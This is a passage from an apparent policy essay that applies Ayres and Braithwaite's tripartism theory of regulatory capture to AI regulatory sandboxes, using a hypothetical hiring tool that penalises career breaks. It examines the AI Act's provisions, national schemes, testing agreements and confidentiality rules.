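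Suppose *L* is 0.7 and the payoffs are again 5, 4, 3 and 0. Cheating with impunity raises the firm's payoff by 1 (from 4 to 5) if it was cooperating before, and by 2 (from 3 to 5) if it was in conflict.

| Groups | Cost of winning everyone over | Net gain if the firm was cooperating | Net gain if it was in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| One | 1.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Two | 2.1 | −1.1 | −0.1 |

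One group is enough to make inefficient capture unprofitable, and two are enough for zero-sum capture. In practice, the cost of capture might rise faster. Ayres and Braithwaite ask what company would be foolish enough to offer a bribe to Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner. Each added group makes it more likely that one is run by somebody like him, in which case the firm would waste whatever it spent on the others.

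The result depends heavily on *L*. If officials drift towards the start-up's view because they like its engineers and use their vocabulary, *L* may be close to zero, and multiplying it by two or three achieves little. With *L* at 0.1, it would take ten groups to make the first kind of cheating unprofitable and twenty for the second. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that capture often costs the firm nothing, because regulators may want a quiet working life or believe that whatever is good for big companies is good for the country. The two argue in response that an official who avoids a quarrel with the firm will now have one with the group. This is convincing for officials who dislike conflict, but less so for those who sincerely agree with the start-up, especially if the group comes to agree too.

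More groups also make efficient capture more expensive, because any one of them can harass an honest firm even if the regulator doesn't. Suppose that bringing one player to an *a* of 0.2 costs 0.3, and that the firm gains 1 by moving from conflict to cooperation. With two groups and the regulator, the total cost is 0.9, so the firm benefits from cooperating. With three groups, the cost is 1.2 and the firm does better by staying in conflict. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want groups to share the culture in which people disapprove of unreasonable demands, but they don't show how an agency could create this culture in an organisation it doesn't control.

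### Does the group want what the law wants?

In the model, every group shares the aims of the statute. Ayres and Braithwaite think that a suitable group will nearly always exist, because a law that hurts business is unlikely to have passed unless some group pushed for it. They name corporate tax as a possible exception. The AI Act is another difficult case because it aims both to protect people's rights and to support innovation. A union or an equality organisation would want to protect rights, and might regard any concession to innovation as capture.

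*Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a 1993 article in *Critical Review*, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite don't take seriously enough the subtle and varied ways interest groups exert influence. It concludes that giving such groups regulatory powers is unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare. If the objection is right, a third player may only add a third set of private interests.

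Ayres and Braithwaite concede much of this. They reject the idea that public and private interests can be neatly separated, and they rely on groups to challenge each other. But a firm doesn't need to win over a group that already shares its interests. They mention the Australian car industry, in which unions and employers had long worked together to keep tariffs high at the expense of car buyers. Something similar could happen in the hiring sandbox. A union that has spent decades defending pay and promotion by seniority might see nothing wrong with a tool that rewards unbroken employment. The start-up would then have two sympathetic partners in the sandbox, and the exit report would record the union's agreement.

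Wansley (2019) sees the self-interest of groups as an opportunity. He argues that when a powerful industry blocks a justified regulation, legislators should strengthen groups that would profit from it in the long run. He says this is how the United States came to regulate climate change, air bags and toxic waste. By this reasoning, the best opponent for the start-up might be a competitor whose tool ignores career breaks. It would have the expertise and a strong motive, though the start-up would be very unlikely to let it read the files. Wansley's examples also concern passing new rules, which is rather different from supervising one company.

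### Can the group enforce the law?

In the model, a group that sees the regulator tolerate cheating goes to court, and an honest judge rules on the evidence. If the group can't enforce anything, the firm has no need to win it over, and the cost of capture falls back towards *L*. The group might still embarrass the officials in public, but the officials can decide how much that matters.

In fourteenth-century England, private people could bring certain prosecutions, known as qui tam suits. The US Congress revived the idea shortly before Ayres and Braithwaite wrote, and many cases against defence contractors soon followed. In *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, Braithwaite (2005) suggested that countries with weak regulators might pay fees for successful private prosecutions.

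Equal standing might achieve little in an EU sandbox, however, because the start-up's protection from fines would presumably limit the union as much as the authority. If the officials have come to accept the start-up's view and advise it that its treatment of career breaks is lawful, their advice would protect it from the union too. The union would then have to challenge the advice itself. The model doesn't cover such a challenge, because in the model the law is clear and only the regulator's willingness to apply it is in doubt.

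### Replacing a group that fails

A firm can capture a public interest group just as it can capture a regulator. Appointing another body to watch the group does not solve the problem, because somebody must then watch that body. Ayres and Braithwaite instead rely on contestability, meaning that other groups can challenge and replace one that fails its public. They take the idea from economics, where a monopolist may keep its prices low for fear that a competitor would otherwise enter the market.

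Different groups can compete for the third player's seat, and people within a group can compete to represent it. If the leaders take bribes, members can vote them out or leave and found a new organisation, and the firm then has to start paying again. If this competition worked perfectly, no amount of money would be enough to secure capture. Even an empty seat may have some effect, because a group could claim it. In the early 1980s, when Braithwaite headed the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations, it could afford to sit on only about fifty of the committees that wrote product standards. For others, it declined a seat "for the time being" and asked for the drafts and minutes.

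The theory doesn't require most people to take an interest. Few consumers read the reports by the federation's representatives, but some staff, executive members and former representatives did, and this was enough for a representative to lose the job occasionally. Ayres and Braithwaite expect long periods of apathy, interrupted now and then by an alarm.

They admit that contestable markets are rare. Airline routes were a favourite example until several studies, one of them by Ayres, found that the routes didn't behave as the theory predicts. They reply that these findings aren't evidence about politics, which is fair, but they have no systematic evidence that groups are easier to replace than airlines. Ross Cheit, who studied how safety standards are written, took the opposite view, that it matters who takes part and not who could have.

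Contestability also requires openness. Ayres and Braithwaite want the state to deny these powers to groups without a democratic constitution and to replace groups that lose popular support. Political parties could name their preferred groups in their election programmes, or citizens could receive vouchers to give to a group, and the state would favour the groups that collect the most. All this assumes that rivals can tell when a group has failed. Ayres and Braithwaite say that contestability may be impossible in the regulation of chemical weapons, because outsiders can't judge decisions they can't see. Less is secret in a hiring sandbox, but the effect is similar. If the union is too lenient about career breaks, a women's organisation that could do better can't find out.

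### The over-zealous group

Firms are more likely to fear a group that can't be satisfied than one that can be bought. In the game, a group's payoff is 4 when the start-up cooperates and nobody interferes, and 5 when the group takes a cooperating start-up to court. Regulators face the same temptation, but studies show that most are gentle. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that there is no such evidence for public interest groups, which may attract combative people. Union leaders sometimes win more votes through a glorious defeat than a sensible compromise, and an environmental group that becomes conciliatory may lose donations.

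Scholz gave Ayres and Braithwaite some reason to worry about tripartism. He compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 US states and found that labour involvement made enforcement less effective at preventing injuries. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that he measured involvement by complaints per worker. Bad enforcement may have caused the complaints, and a right to complain is much weaker than a right to take part in negotiations.

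Their main reply is that exclusion makes groups more zealous. A group that rarely gets a chance to influence a decision has reason to demand as much as possible when it does, because it expects the others to undo its gains later. It also can't offer its members results, so it offers them symbolic victories. A group with a permanent seat can win things its members notice, and it has a relationship to protect. A group that can't see the files is also likely to sue honest firms by mistake. They name the Australian Council of Trade Unions and the Swedish Trade Union Confederation as powerful groups that prefer negotiation. The Australian example is based largely on what one of them saw over four years on a national economic council, so it is more of an informed impression than a test.

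Giving the group a seat could also benefit the start-up. If the officials and the start-up privately agree on a tolerable gap in scores, a campaign by the group may force them to reopen the deal after the start-up has built its product around it. The start-up then pays for compliance twice, which is the sucker's payoff. The group is less likely to start such a campaign if it took part in the original agreement.

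Still, the reply depends on a lasting relationship, and a sandbox project may last only six months. A union that joins for one hiring tool and doesn't expect another invitation is in much the same position as an excluded group, and by Ayres and Braithwaite's own reasoning should press for everything at once. A permanent seat across all of the authority's projects would give it more reason to be patient, but also more time to become friends with the officials.

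Ayres and Braithwaite had little field evidence, but it suggested that weak third parties were a bigger problem than overzealous ones. Joseph Rees studied a US programme in which joint committees of managers and workers took over much of the safety inspection on their sites. They usually agreed quickly on practical solutions, including for hazards that no regulation covered. In serious disputes, however, managers refused any change that the rules didn't require. They sometimes announced what the rules meant without giving reasons, and one labour representative recalled that a superintendent would usually say, "This is the way it is boys."

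Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that the state must pay for technical and legal help because legal rights alone are not enough. They say tripartism won't work if the weaker party has no power base and no source of information. Both are hard to secure in the hiring sandbox. Union members on a building site can see an unguarded machine, but women with career breaks can't see their scores and have no organisation that unites them.

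### Settled rules and new ones

Besides the game, Ayres and Braithwaite make a simpler argument from bargaining. Suppose the law requires a protection level of 10. The regulator asks for 10 and the firm for 8, so they settle on about 9. If a group joins and asks for 12, the result should move back towards 10. The group would do harm only if its demands were extreme. If it had as much power as the firm and asked for more than 14, the midpoint between them would be above 11, which is further from the legal requirement than 9. Ayres and Braithwaite consider this highly implausible, since groups rarely match industry in power.

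This argument assumes that everybody knows the law requires 10. Ayres and Braithwaite explicitly limit their discussion to applying "laws and regulations that have already been settled". They add that a single group would be too narrow a basis for using tripartism to make rules. When the US Environmental Protection Agency began to negotiate draft rules with the interested parties, critics complained that the process shut others out.

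A sandbox does some of both. Officials check a tool against requirements that are already clear, but they also settle open questions, such as how large a gap in scores is acceptable, and the whole industry may later follow their answers. On those questions, nobody can say whether the start-up is at 8 or 10. The union may sincerely believe that the start-up is cheating while the start-up sincerely believes that it is complying. Each will then see the other's next move as an attack, and tit for tat can turn into a long quarrel. Full access to the files wouldn't prevent this, because the disagreement is about the standard.

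The absence of other groups also matters more when a decision will apply beyond one case. They lose little by being absent when one union helps decide that a start-up has broken a clear rule. But if the union helps settle how every hiring tool may treat gaps in employment, the decision also affects carers, disabled people, former prisoners and immigrants, whose gaps have different causes. One union may be enough when officials check a single tool, but an interpretation they intend to reuse would need wider consultation, and probably publication before it takes effect.

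### A theory without a test

Ayres and Braithwaite called their case "purely theoretical" in 1991, and their book said tripartism was not yet a practical proposal. They hadn't compared its costs with those of ordinary regulation, and they expected it to work in some places and fail in others. Braithwaite has since become more confident. His website summarises the theory as the claim that regulation without a third party "will be captured and corrupted by money power". He offers the studies listed there as evidence for responsive regulation as a whole, a much broader approach in which regulators begin with persuasion and escalate to penalties. The model supports the weaker claim that a third party can make capture unprofitable if it shares the law's aims, can enforce the law and is costly to win over.

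Ayres and Braithwaite chose nursing homes in Australia and other countries as a first test because they could think of no group harder to empower than the residents. Most were poor, many were afraid to complain, and in the United States staff physically restrained 38% of residents. Under the plan, an elected residents' council could talk to inspectors, take part in negotiations over improvements and bring cases with publicly funded lawyers. The council could also monitor the home between inspections. If the home promised to stop serving cold food, residents would know by the next meal whether it had, while an inspector might not return for a year.

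## The role outsiders have in AI sandboxes today

No AI regulatory sandbox appears to give an outside group the powers that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted for nursing-home residents. A few schemes invite outsiders to advise on admissions or test systems, but the regulator or the company decides whether to ask them.

### What the AI Act permits

Under Article 57(4) of the AI Act, a sandbox authority must cooperate with other relevant authorities where appropriate, but it "may allow for the involvement of other actors within the AI ecosystem" (*Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, ai-act-law.eu). The authority running the hiring project could therefore invite a union, but the article does not require it to.

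Article 58 is a little stronger because it requires the Commission's detailed rules to ensure that sandboxes "facilitate the involvement of other relevant actors within the AI ecosystem". The European Commission's *Article 58*, an online copy that predates the Digital Omnibus, lists examples such as standardisation organisations, companies, testing facilities, research labs, individual researchers and notified bodies, which check certain high-risk systems before sale. The list omits trade unions, consumer organisations and other civil society groups, but the words "such as" leave it open, so an authority could still count a union as a relevant actor. Most of the examples, however, are bodies that help companies build, test or certify products.

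Civil society appears only in recital 139, in the introductory text of the EU AI Act. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but create no obligations of their own. Under the recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, authorities "could allow for the involvement" of various bodies, with civil society organisations listed last.

The Digital Omnibus also changed Article 58. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*, the Commission's rules must now cover the involvement of data protection authorities. This strengthens another regulator's position but does nothing for outside groups.

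### The implementing regulation

The Commission presented a draft of its detailed rules on 2 December 2025 and adopted them on 10 November 2026 as Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), on a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, reproduces the recitals. If the final text kept the draft's entry-into-force clause, the regulation took effect on 1 December 2026.

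Under recital 18, authorities "should, where appropriate, facilitate involvement" of several kinds of actors, including civil society organisations. "Should facilitate" is firmer than the Act's "could allow", but the authority still judges what is appropriate. The wording is unchanged from the draft after eleven months of revision.

The binding articles of the European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) don't mention civil society. Article 4(5) requires authorities to involve the actors from Article 58 of the AI Act, and its own examples are testing facilities, innovation hubs, centres of excellence and AI Factories, which give AI developers access to supercomputers.

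Under the draft, the authority alone selects projects. It must consider how far each one serves the public interest, but the adopted recitals let it count contributions to competitiveness towards that interest. The hiring start-up could therefore score well by strengthening the European AI industry, whatever its tool does for applicants. A newer passage in the recitals is more encouraging because it treats better safeguards for fundamental rights as a form of innovation, which could help a company whose tool ignores career breaks gain admission.

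Once a project is under way, the start-up and the authority can change the sandbox plan only if both consent. Besides acting on serious risks, the authority can suspend the project if the start-up breaches the plan or gives good reasons for stopping. A union has no matching right to request a suspension.

A start-up can appeal if the authority rejects its application. The adopted recitals give it the right to a hearing and access to its own file in that appeal, and require the authority to give reasons. Tripartism would give the union stronger versions of these rights, but here they belong to the company. A union that thinks the authority should have rejected the hiring tool would have to look for a way to challenge the decision under national administrative law.

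The draft has detailed rules on what companies pay and none on paying outsiders. A union would have to fund its own analyst.

### What the consultation asked for

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, commented on the draft in March 2026 (EDPS, 2026). It wanted sandbox authorities to consider, when selecting projects, whether other public authorities needed to be involved. It also wanted them to consult these other authorities about risks to fundamental rights, since a sandbox authority can halt a test over such risks. It proposed nothing for civil society, though its comments covered only data protection.

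The adopted recitals partly address this. Under them, the sandbox authority should involve other authorities, including those that protect fundamental rights, "as appropriate" when a project raises issues within their remit. The draft mentioned only data protection authorities. The Commission also invited public comments, but there appears to be no public collection of the replies, so it is unclear whether unions or consumer groups asked for a role.

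A national equality body may now be better placed than a union to look into the hiring tool. As the EDPS notes, Article 77 of the AI Act lets authorities that enforce fundamental rights request documents about high-risk systems from the sandbox authority. EU directives from 2024 also require equality bodies to have some right to act in court. An equality body could read about the tool's lower scores for career breaks and act on them, if it knew the project existed.

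Involving the equality body could backfire, however, because the start-up's protection from fines can extend to the laws that the body enforces. If the body can impose fines and helps supervise the project, it may be unable to fine the start-up as long as the start-up follows its advice. It might do more for applicants by staying outside the sandbox and asking for the documents.

Civil society has a formal place at EU level in the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the member states. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Forum elected two co-chairs, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, and one from an AI company. Its members discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for advice. Two days later, member state representatives compared their countries' experiences with sandboxes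 at a separate meeting of the AI Board, which they make up. The Forum could advise on how authorities should run sandboxes, but it has no role in individual projects.

Each authority decides whether to include outsiders, and Article 58 requires that participation in one country's sandbox carry the same legal effects across the EU. If one country gave a trade union a seat and its neighbour did not, a start-up could apply to the neighbour without any legal disadvantage.

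### Norway, Spain and Germany

Norway has come closest to giving outsiders a regular role. Datatilsynet, its data protection authority, set up a sandbox for AI in 2020 and chose its first four projects from 25 applications. Under its published framework, an external reference group assessed how applicants would benefit society, and the authority then chose among them. The group's members were a state agency that supports business, a research institute, the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud, and Tekna, a trade union for graduates in science and technology.

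A union and an equality body could thus influence admissions before officials formed a relationship with any company. For the hiring tool, they could have asked at the start which applicants it marks down. But members of the union, Tekna, are more likely to build such a tool than to be harmed by it. The group could only advise, and there appears to be no public record of it opposing a project or of whether its members were paid.

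Affected people also contributed to one of the first projects. The security company Secure Practice wanted to profile employees by how likely they were to fall for fraudulent emails, so that it could adapt their training. The project held focus groups with employees and trade union representatives. Focus groups cost little and would suit the hiring tool, because women with career breaks could explain what a lower score means to them. But the organizers choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers, and the participants have no later chance to object.

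In Spain, the digital ministry selected the sandbox projects. The 2023 royal decree behind the scheme allows for independent expert advisers from universities, professional bodies, associations or business. An adviser could come from a consumer association, but would serve as an expert, not as a representative of consumers. There appears to be no public record of a union, consumer organisation or equality group taking part in any of the twelve projects, or of what the advisers thought of the projects.

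The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal data protection commissioner and a state ministry ran Germany's pilot sandbox as a simulation, so no real disputes were at stake. The final report from the Hessian Ministry for Digitalisation and Innovation (2026) includes recommendations from ZEVEDI, an academic centre in Hesse for responsible digitalisation. Researchers can tell a regulator things that the company won't, but they aren't accountable to the people the system affects, who can't replace them.

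### Schemes that relax the rules

Unlike the EU's schemes, the British and American ones can temporarily exempt a company from some laws. An outsider's right to enforce a law is of little use while the company is exempt from it, so outsiders' involvement matters most when officials decide on the exemption.

The UK government proposed an AI Growth Lab in October 2025. Either central government or the regulators would run it, and companies would test products under licences with some rules suspended. Officials could end a test and impose fines if a company broke the terms of its licence. The government suggested that some protections, including those for consumers and workers, should not be open to suspension. A clear list of these protections, if Parliament made it binding, would protect job applicants more reliably than a seat for a union. The proposal described supervision by technical and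 regulatory experts but offered outside groups no formal seat, payment or right of appeal.

Utah already has a working scheme, run by its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which a 2024 law created. The office picks topics to study and signs "regulatory mitigation" agreements with companies, usually for twelve months. An agreement can reduce fines, give the company time to correct a breach before any penalty, and settle when it must compensate users. The office may consult companies, universities and other knowledgeable stakeholders when it chooses topics. The law doesn't require it to consult user representatives about a particular agreement, even though the agreement may limit users' compensation. The law also doesn't give these representatives money or a way to contest the agreement.

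Texas is unusual because its law explicitly addresses capture. Since January 2026, companies there have been able to test AI systems for up to 36 months without certain licences or rules. The state's Department of Information Resources runs the programme in consultation with a seven-member AI council appointed by the governor, the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the state house. The council's tasks include evaluating possible regulatory capture, such as undue influence by technology companies.

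The council can't issue binding rules or override an agency, and its members are chosen by politicians, not by any group of users. Participating companies must send the department quarterly reports that include feedback from consumers and other affected people. The start-up with the hiring tool would therefore summarise the complaints against itself. Only the attorney general can enforce the AI law, but the attorney general cannot act against a participant over a rule that the programme has waived.

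### Paid testers in Singapore

Singapore brings outsiders into the testing. In 2025 its Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation, which the authority set up, ran a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. They then turned the pilot into an ongoing scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

Unlike most unions, the testers have the skill to find faults that the company missed. A good tester could discover within days that the hiring tool penalises career breaks. But testers work with the company on jointly agreed questions, and many hope for more business from such companies. A tester that disagrees with the company's response can say so in its findings, but Singapore has no general AI law under which anyone could take the matter further.

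This arrangement could still help an outside group elsewhere. If a union could choose one of these firms and have the state pay, it would overcome much of its disadvantage in expertise.

### Testing agreements with AI developers

Governments also test AI models under private agreements with developers, outside any sandbox scheme. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Later that year it and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes gave the companies their findings before release and then published reports.

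Like sandboxes, these arrangements are voluntary and mostly confidential, and they involve close cooperation. The company decides which model to submit and when. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading developers hadn't given the British institute early access to their latest models, months after publicly agreeing to such testing.

Neither institute can stop a release, so a company gains less by capturing one than by capturing a regulator. The company can still benefit from the institute's name, since the public may mistake a government test for approval. Neither government appears to have published the agreements. More than 200 organisations, some of them civil society groups, joined a consortium that advised the American institute on guidelines, but membership gave them no role in the tests.

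Some independent evaluators do get access. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, has tested models for several developers and doesn't accept payment from them for the work. This financial independence is a safeguard, but METR still depends on the companies for access and can't stop them from releasing a model it considers unsafe.

A discussion draft in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make access compulsory. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The evaluators would spend even more time with engineers than sandbox staff do, so they could also come to share the companies' outlook. The liability rule is closer to the third power of tripartism because it would give injured people a claim that doesn't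 depend on the evaluators' opinion, but they could use it only after the harm.

### The schemes against the three powers

In the table, "none" means that a scheme's rules give outside groups no such power, though officials may invite them informally. None of the schemes appears to fund a group to represent affected people. The column on standing has the most "none" entries, and in Ayres and Braithwaite's model a group without standing does little to make capture harder. None of these schemes has tried tripartism, so they can't show whether it works.

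| Scheme | Who selects projects | Regulator's information | Seat in negotiations | Standing to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules | National authority | None for civil society; fundamental rights authorities can request documents | By invitation only | None |
| Spain | Digital ministry | No public record of access | No public record of a seat; ministry may use expert advisers | None |
| Norway | Data protection authority, with advice from a reference group | Reference group assessed applicants | Advice on admissions; focus groups in one project | None |
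| Germany (simulation) | Three public bodies | No public record of access | Recommendations from researchers | None |
| UK AI Growth Lab (2025 proposal) | Central government or regulators | None proposed | None proposed | None proposed |
| Utah | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | None | Office may consult stakeholders on topics | None |
| Texas | Department of Information Resources | None | None for outside groups; appointed council advises | None; attorney general only |
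| Singapore | Authority and AI Verify Foundation | Testers see what their test requires | Testing firms only | None |
| US and UK testing agreements | Developer offers models | No published agreement | None | None |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Does not apply | Government evaluators only | None for outside groups | Developers liable to third parties after harm |

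## What outsiders may know when tests are confidential

The first of the three powers in tripartism, access to the regulator's information, conflicts with the confidentiality of sandbox tests. The start-up is open with officials partly because it expects nobody else to see what it shows them. Ayres and Braithwaite would let the union and all its members see it too.

### The duty of confidentiality

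Article 78 of the AI Act has applied since August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. It covers the Commission, national authorities, notified bodies and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application" of the Act. They must protect, in particular, the trade secrets, confidential business information and source code they come across in their work (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*). A union that helped to supervise the hiring tool would probably have this duty even if it signed no confidentiality agreement.

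Some of what the union learned might not legally be secret. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, information is a trade secret only if it isn't generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. The start-up's scoring formula easily qualifies. The fact that the tool marks down women with career breaks is harder to classify, since keeping it secret is valuable mainly because customers might dislike it. But "confidential business information" is a vaguer category, and an official who fears a lawsuit will probably include the fact in it.

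Article 78 also makes an exception for cases listed in Article 5 of the directive. These include people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the general public interest, and workers who give their representatives information the representatives need to do their job. An engineer at the start-up might rely on this exception. But it mostly works as a defence for somebody who already faces a claim, so a union couldn't rely on it for regular access.

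A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 leans towards secrecy. Rather than choosing between transparency and secrecy, it proposes giving regulators access on "confidential but enforceable terms". The proposal concerns regulators' access to company information, but lawmakers could use the same approach for a union, giving it a right to see the file and penalising it for leaks.

### Why companies want secrecy

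The European Commission's *Recital 167* gives "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities at EU and national level as the reason for the confidentiality duty. An authority in one country will hesitate to send a file to another if it expects the file to leak.

Companies have their own reasons for keeping tests confidential. If details of how the start-up weighs experience got out, competitors could copy the method and applicants could tailor their applications to it. The test data may be real people's old job applications, which the start-up may have no right to show to a union. Some firms might avoid the sandbox if they feared leaks.

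The start-up may also worry that a rejected applicant will use its admitted failures against it in court. This is a weaker reason for secrecy, because secrecy would keep the information from the people the tool may have harmed. The worry still affects what the start-up tells officials, as the airlines' behaviour showed when the FAA promised not to release their reports.

### Who sees the exit report

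Outsiders are most likely to learn what happened from the exit report. Under the European Commission's December 2025 draft of the sandbox rules, the authority must give the company this report within two months of the project's end. It has to describe the main regulatory issues, how the parties resolved them, any serious incidents, and lessons for similar cases. If career breaks were a main issue in the hiring project, the report should show what the officials accepted.

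However, under Article 57(8) of the Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, even the Commission and the AI Board may read the report only if the company agrees. Companies can also block publication, and will presumably do so less often when a report is favorable to them. A union that studied the published reports would therefore get too positive an impression of how an authority treats companies.

The draft also lets the authority publish "relevant key findings" from the report as long as they contain nothing confidential, and the draft doesn't mention the company's consent. The EDPS asked the Commission to clarify how this option fits with full publication, and in particular whether the authority can use it only when the company has refused that. Either reading would help job applicants, because after a refusal the authority could still announce that it had accepted a lower score for career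 breaks, if that finding wasn't confidential.

Under the draft, the start-up is asked to identify, "to the best of their ability", which information in the sandbox plan might be confidential, and the authority may presume that it can disclose the rest. Since the parties agree the plan before testing begins, the start-up has to label results that don't exist yet, and a careful lawyer would try to label all of them. The authority must agree to the plan, so officials could presumably resist a blanket label. A union that wants openness should therefore argue about the labels at the start, though the draft gives it no right to do so. The adopted articles may differ on these points.

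The draft also requires authorities to publish benchmarks and testing tools from sandboxes if these have proved useful for compliance and publishing them doesn't infringe intellectual property. The authority could publish its method for measuring the effect of career breaks without disclosing how the start-up's tool performed. Researchers could then apply the method to similar tools already on sale.

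### When the group can't tell whether the firm is honest

Suppose the union gets standing to enforce the law but sees none of the results. *Responsive Regulation* includes a proof that such a group will always prefer to enforce. Let *p* be the group's estimate of the probability that the firm is complying in good faith. The group's expected payoff is *p*T + (1 − *p*)P if it enforces and *p*R + (1 − *p*)S if it holds back. Because T is greater than R and P is greater than S, enforcing yields more whatever *p* is.

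With the earlier payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 0 and a 90% chance that the start-up is honest, the union's expected payoff is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8 if it enforces and 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6 if it holds back. The difference shrinks as the union's trust grows, but even a union certain of the start-up's honesty would get 5 by enforcing and 4 by holding back.

This last case shows that we can learn little about the role of information from the proof alone, because even a fully informed group does better by enforcing in a single-round game. Information matters when the game repeats because it lets the union play tit for tat. Without it, the union has nothing to respond to and does the same thing every time, so the start-up gains nothing from being honest.

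A half-informed group sometimes attacks an honest firm, which makes honesty less rewarding, and sometimes overlooks a cheating one, which makes cheating more rewarding. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that both errors encourage cheating, but they don't estimate how many errors it takes to make firms cheat. The table below shows this for the same payoffs. It assumes that the group enforces whenever it believes the firm is cheating, that an uncaptured regulator always recognises and punishes cheating, and that a captured one never does.

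| How often the group misjudges the firm | Payoff to an honest firm | Payoff to a cheat, captured regulator | Payoff to a cheat, uncaptured regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Never | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 time in 10 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 1 time in 5 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3 |
| 3 times in 10 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3 |

If the regulator is captured, a firm gains by cheating when there is no group. A group that errs one time in ten makes honesty the better choice. One that errs one time in five doesn't, but it still reduces the gain from cheating, so it is better than no group. If the regulator isn't captured, the firm has good reason to be honest without any group, and a group that errs three times in ten removes that reason. A half-informed group can therefore be worse than none, but mainly where the regulator was already doing its job. A union that can't see the file can't easily tell which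 kind of regulator it is dealing with.

The table probably overstates the harm from false accusations because it assumes that every one succeeds. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that a group seeking conflict would have to persuade a judge against the evidence of both the regulator and the firm. Since no current sandbox gives outsiders standing, a union that made a mistaken accusation would more likely harm the start-up through the press than in court.

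The union could make either mistake about the hiring tool. A summary might show that men and women receive the same average score, which would hide a penalty that affects only women with career breaks. Or the union might learn that applicants with breaks score eight points lower, but not that many of them had lapsed professional licences and had applied for jobs that require a current one. To avoid these mistakes, the union would need to compare equally qualified applicants, which requires the detailed results and someone who can analyse them.

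### What the members can't see

Giving the full file only to the union's representative would solve this problem, but ordinary members could not then check the representative's work. Tripartism opens the file to them because a few will read it and replace a representative who fails them, as occasionally happened in the consumer federation that Braithwaite headed.

A confidentiality agreement shuts out those few readers. If the representative in the hiring project accepts the start-up's view of career breaks after a few friendly months, nobody in the union or a rival organisation can find out. The representative also can't ask women returning to work how large a penalty they would consider fair, because the question would reveal that a penalty exists.

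Secrecy also hurts a representative who does well. Suppose she drops a demand for more tests and the start-up halves the penalty in return. She can't tell the members what cooperating achieved, so they see only months of silence. That gives her more reason to start the kind of public fight that excluded groups rely on.

In a note, Ayres and Braithwaite accept confidential discussions between some of the players as long as all the players can eventually debate the resulting agreements openly. They were thinking of the regulator, the firm and the public interest group, but the idea could extend to the group's members, who could do without the minutes if they learned the terms of the deal.

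### Cleared representatives and tiers of access

The simplest remedy is for the authority to vet one or two people from the union and show them everything in return for a promise of secrecy. They could judge the start-up, but the union's other members would have to take their word for it. If the authority can withdraw their clearance, it also has power over them.

German works councils, which employees elect to represent them at a company, show that elected representatives can work under secrecy rules. Council members may not reveal trade secrets that the employer has expressly marked as secret, but they may discuss them with each other. Since 2021, councils have also had a legal right to bring in an expert when they have to assess an AI system. Employees can still judge the council by its results, since they know their own pay and hours. A woman whom the hiring tool rejects usually sees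 only the rejection, so she has much less basis for such a judgment.

Clearing people from two rival organisations to read the confidential file would help. If the union's representative and one from a women's organisation both read it, either could say publicly, without giving figures, that the other had been too lenient. This preserves some of the competition on which tripartism relies, but it adds a person who might leak, and the two might become friends and be less willing to criticise each other.

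Another remedy is to give different people access to different information. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes such a system in the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. Authorities receive the most sensitive information in confidence, companies that build on a model get the information they need to do so, and the public gets a summary of the training content.

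For the hiring tool, an expert appointed by the union could examine the code and training data, and the representative could read the full test results. All the members could learn how much the tool penalises career breaks and whether the authority considers the penalty lawful. Telling several hundred thousand members is much the same as publishing, so any tier that restores accountability can include only information the start-up would accept being made public.

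Who does the sorting therefore matters. An average penalty reveals little about how to build the tool, and the authority's interpretation of the law doesn't belong to the start-up. But if the start-up does the sorting, the figure that matters most to applicants may end up in the narrowest tier.

### Protective orders

US utility regulators have a more developed way to give outsiders access to confidential evidence. When a utility asks a state commission for permission to raise prices, it has to justify its costs, and the evidence may include fuel contracts that it doesn't want its suppliers' competitors to see. The commission or its judge can issue a protective order, which lets the other parties to the case read such documents under set conditions.

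Typically, the utility marks the documents it considers confidential. Named lawyers and experts on the other side sign an undertaking to use the documents only for that case and to return or destroy them afterwards. For the most sensitive material, the order may exclude anyone who works for a competitor. The parties file their arguments in two versions, a complete one for the commission and a public one with the confidential passages blacked out. A party that thinks the utility has marked too much can challenge the label, and the judge decides.

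In the hiring project, the union's analyst would sign a confidentiality agreement and receive the table on career breaks. The union could then publish an objection without the figures, and argue that the size of the penalty for career breaks should never have been confidential. Its members would at least know that their representative had objected, and roughly why.

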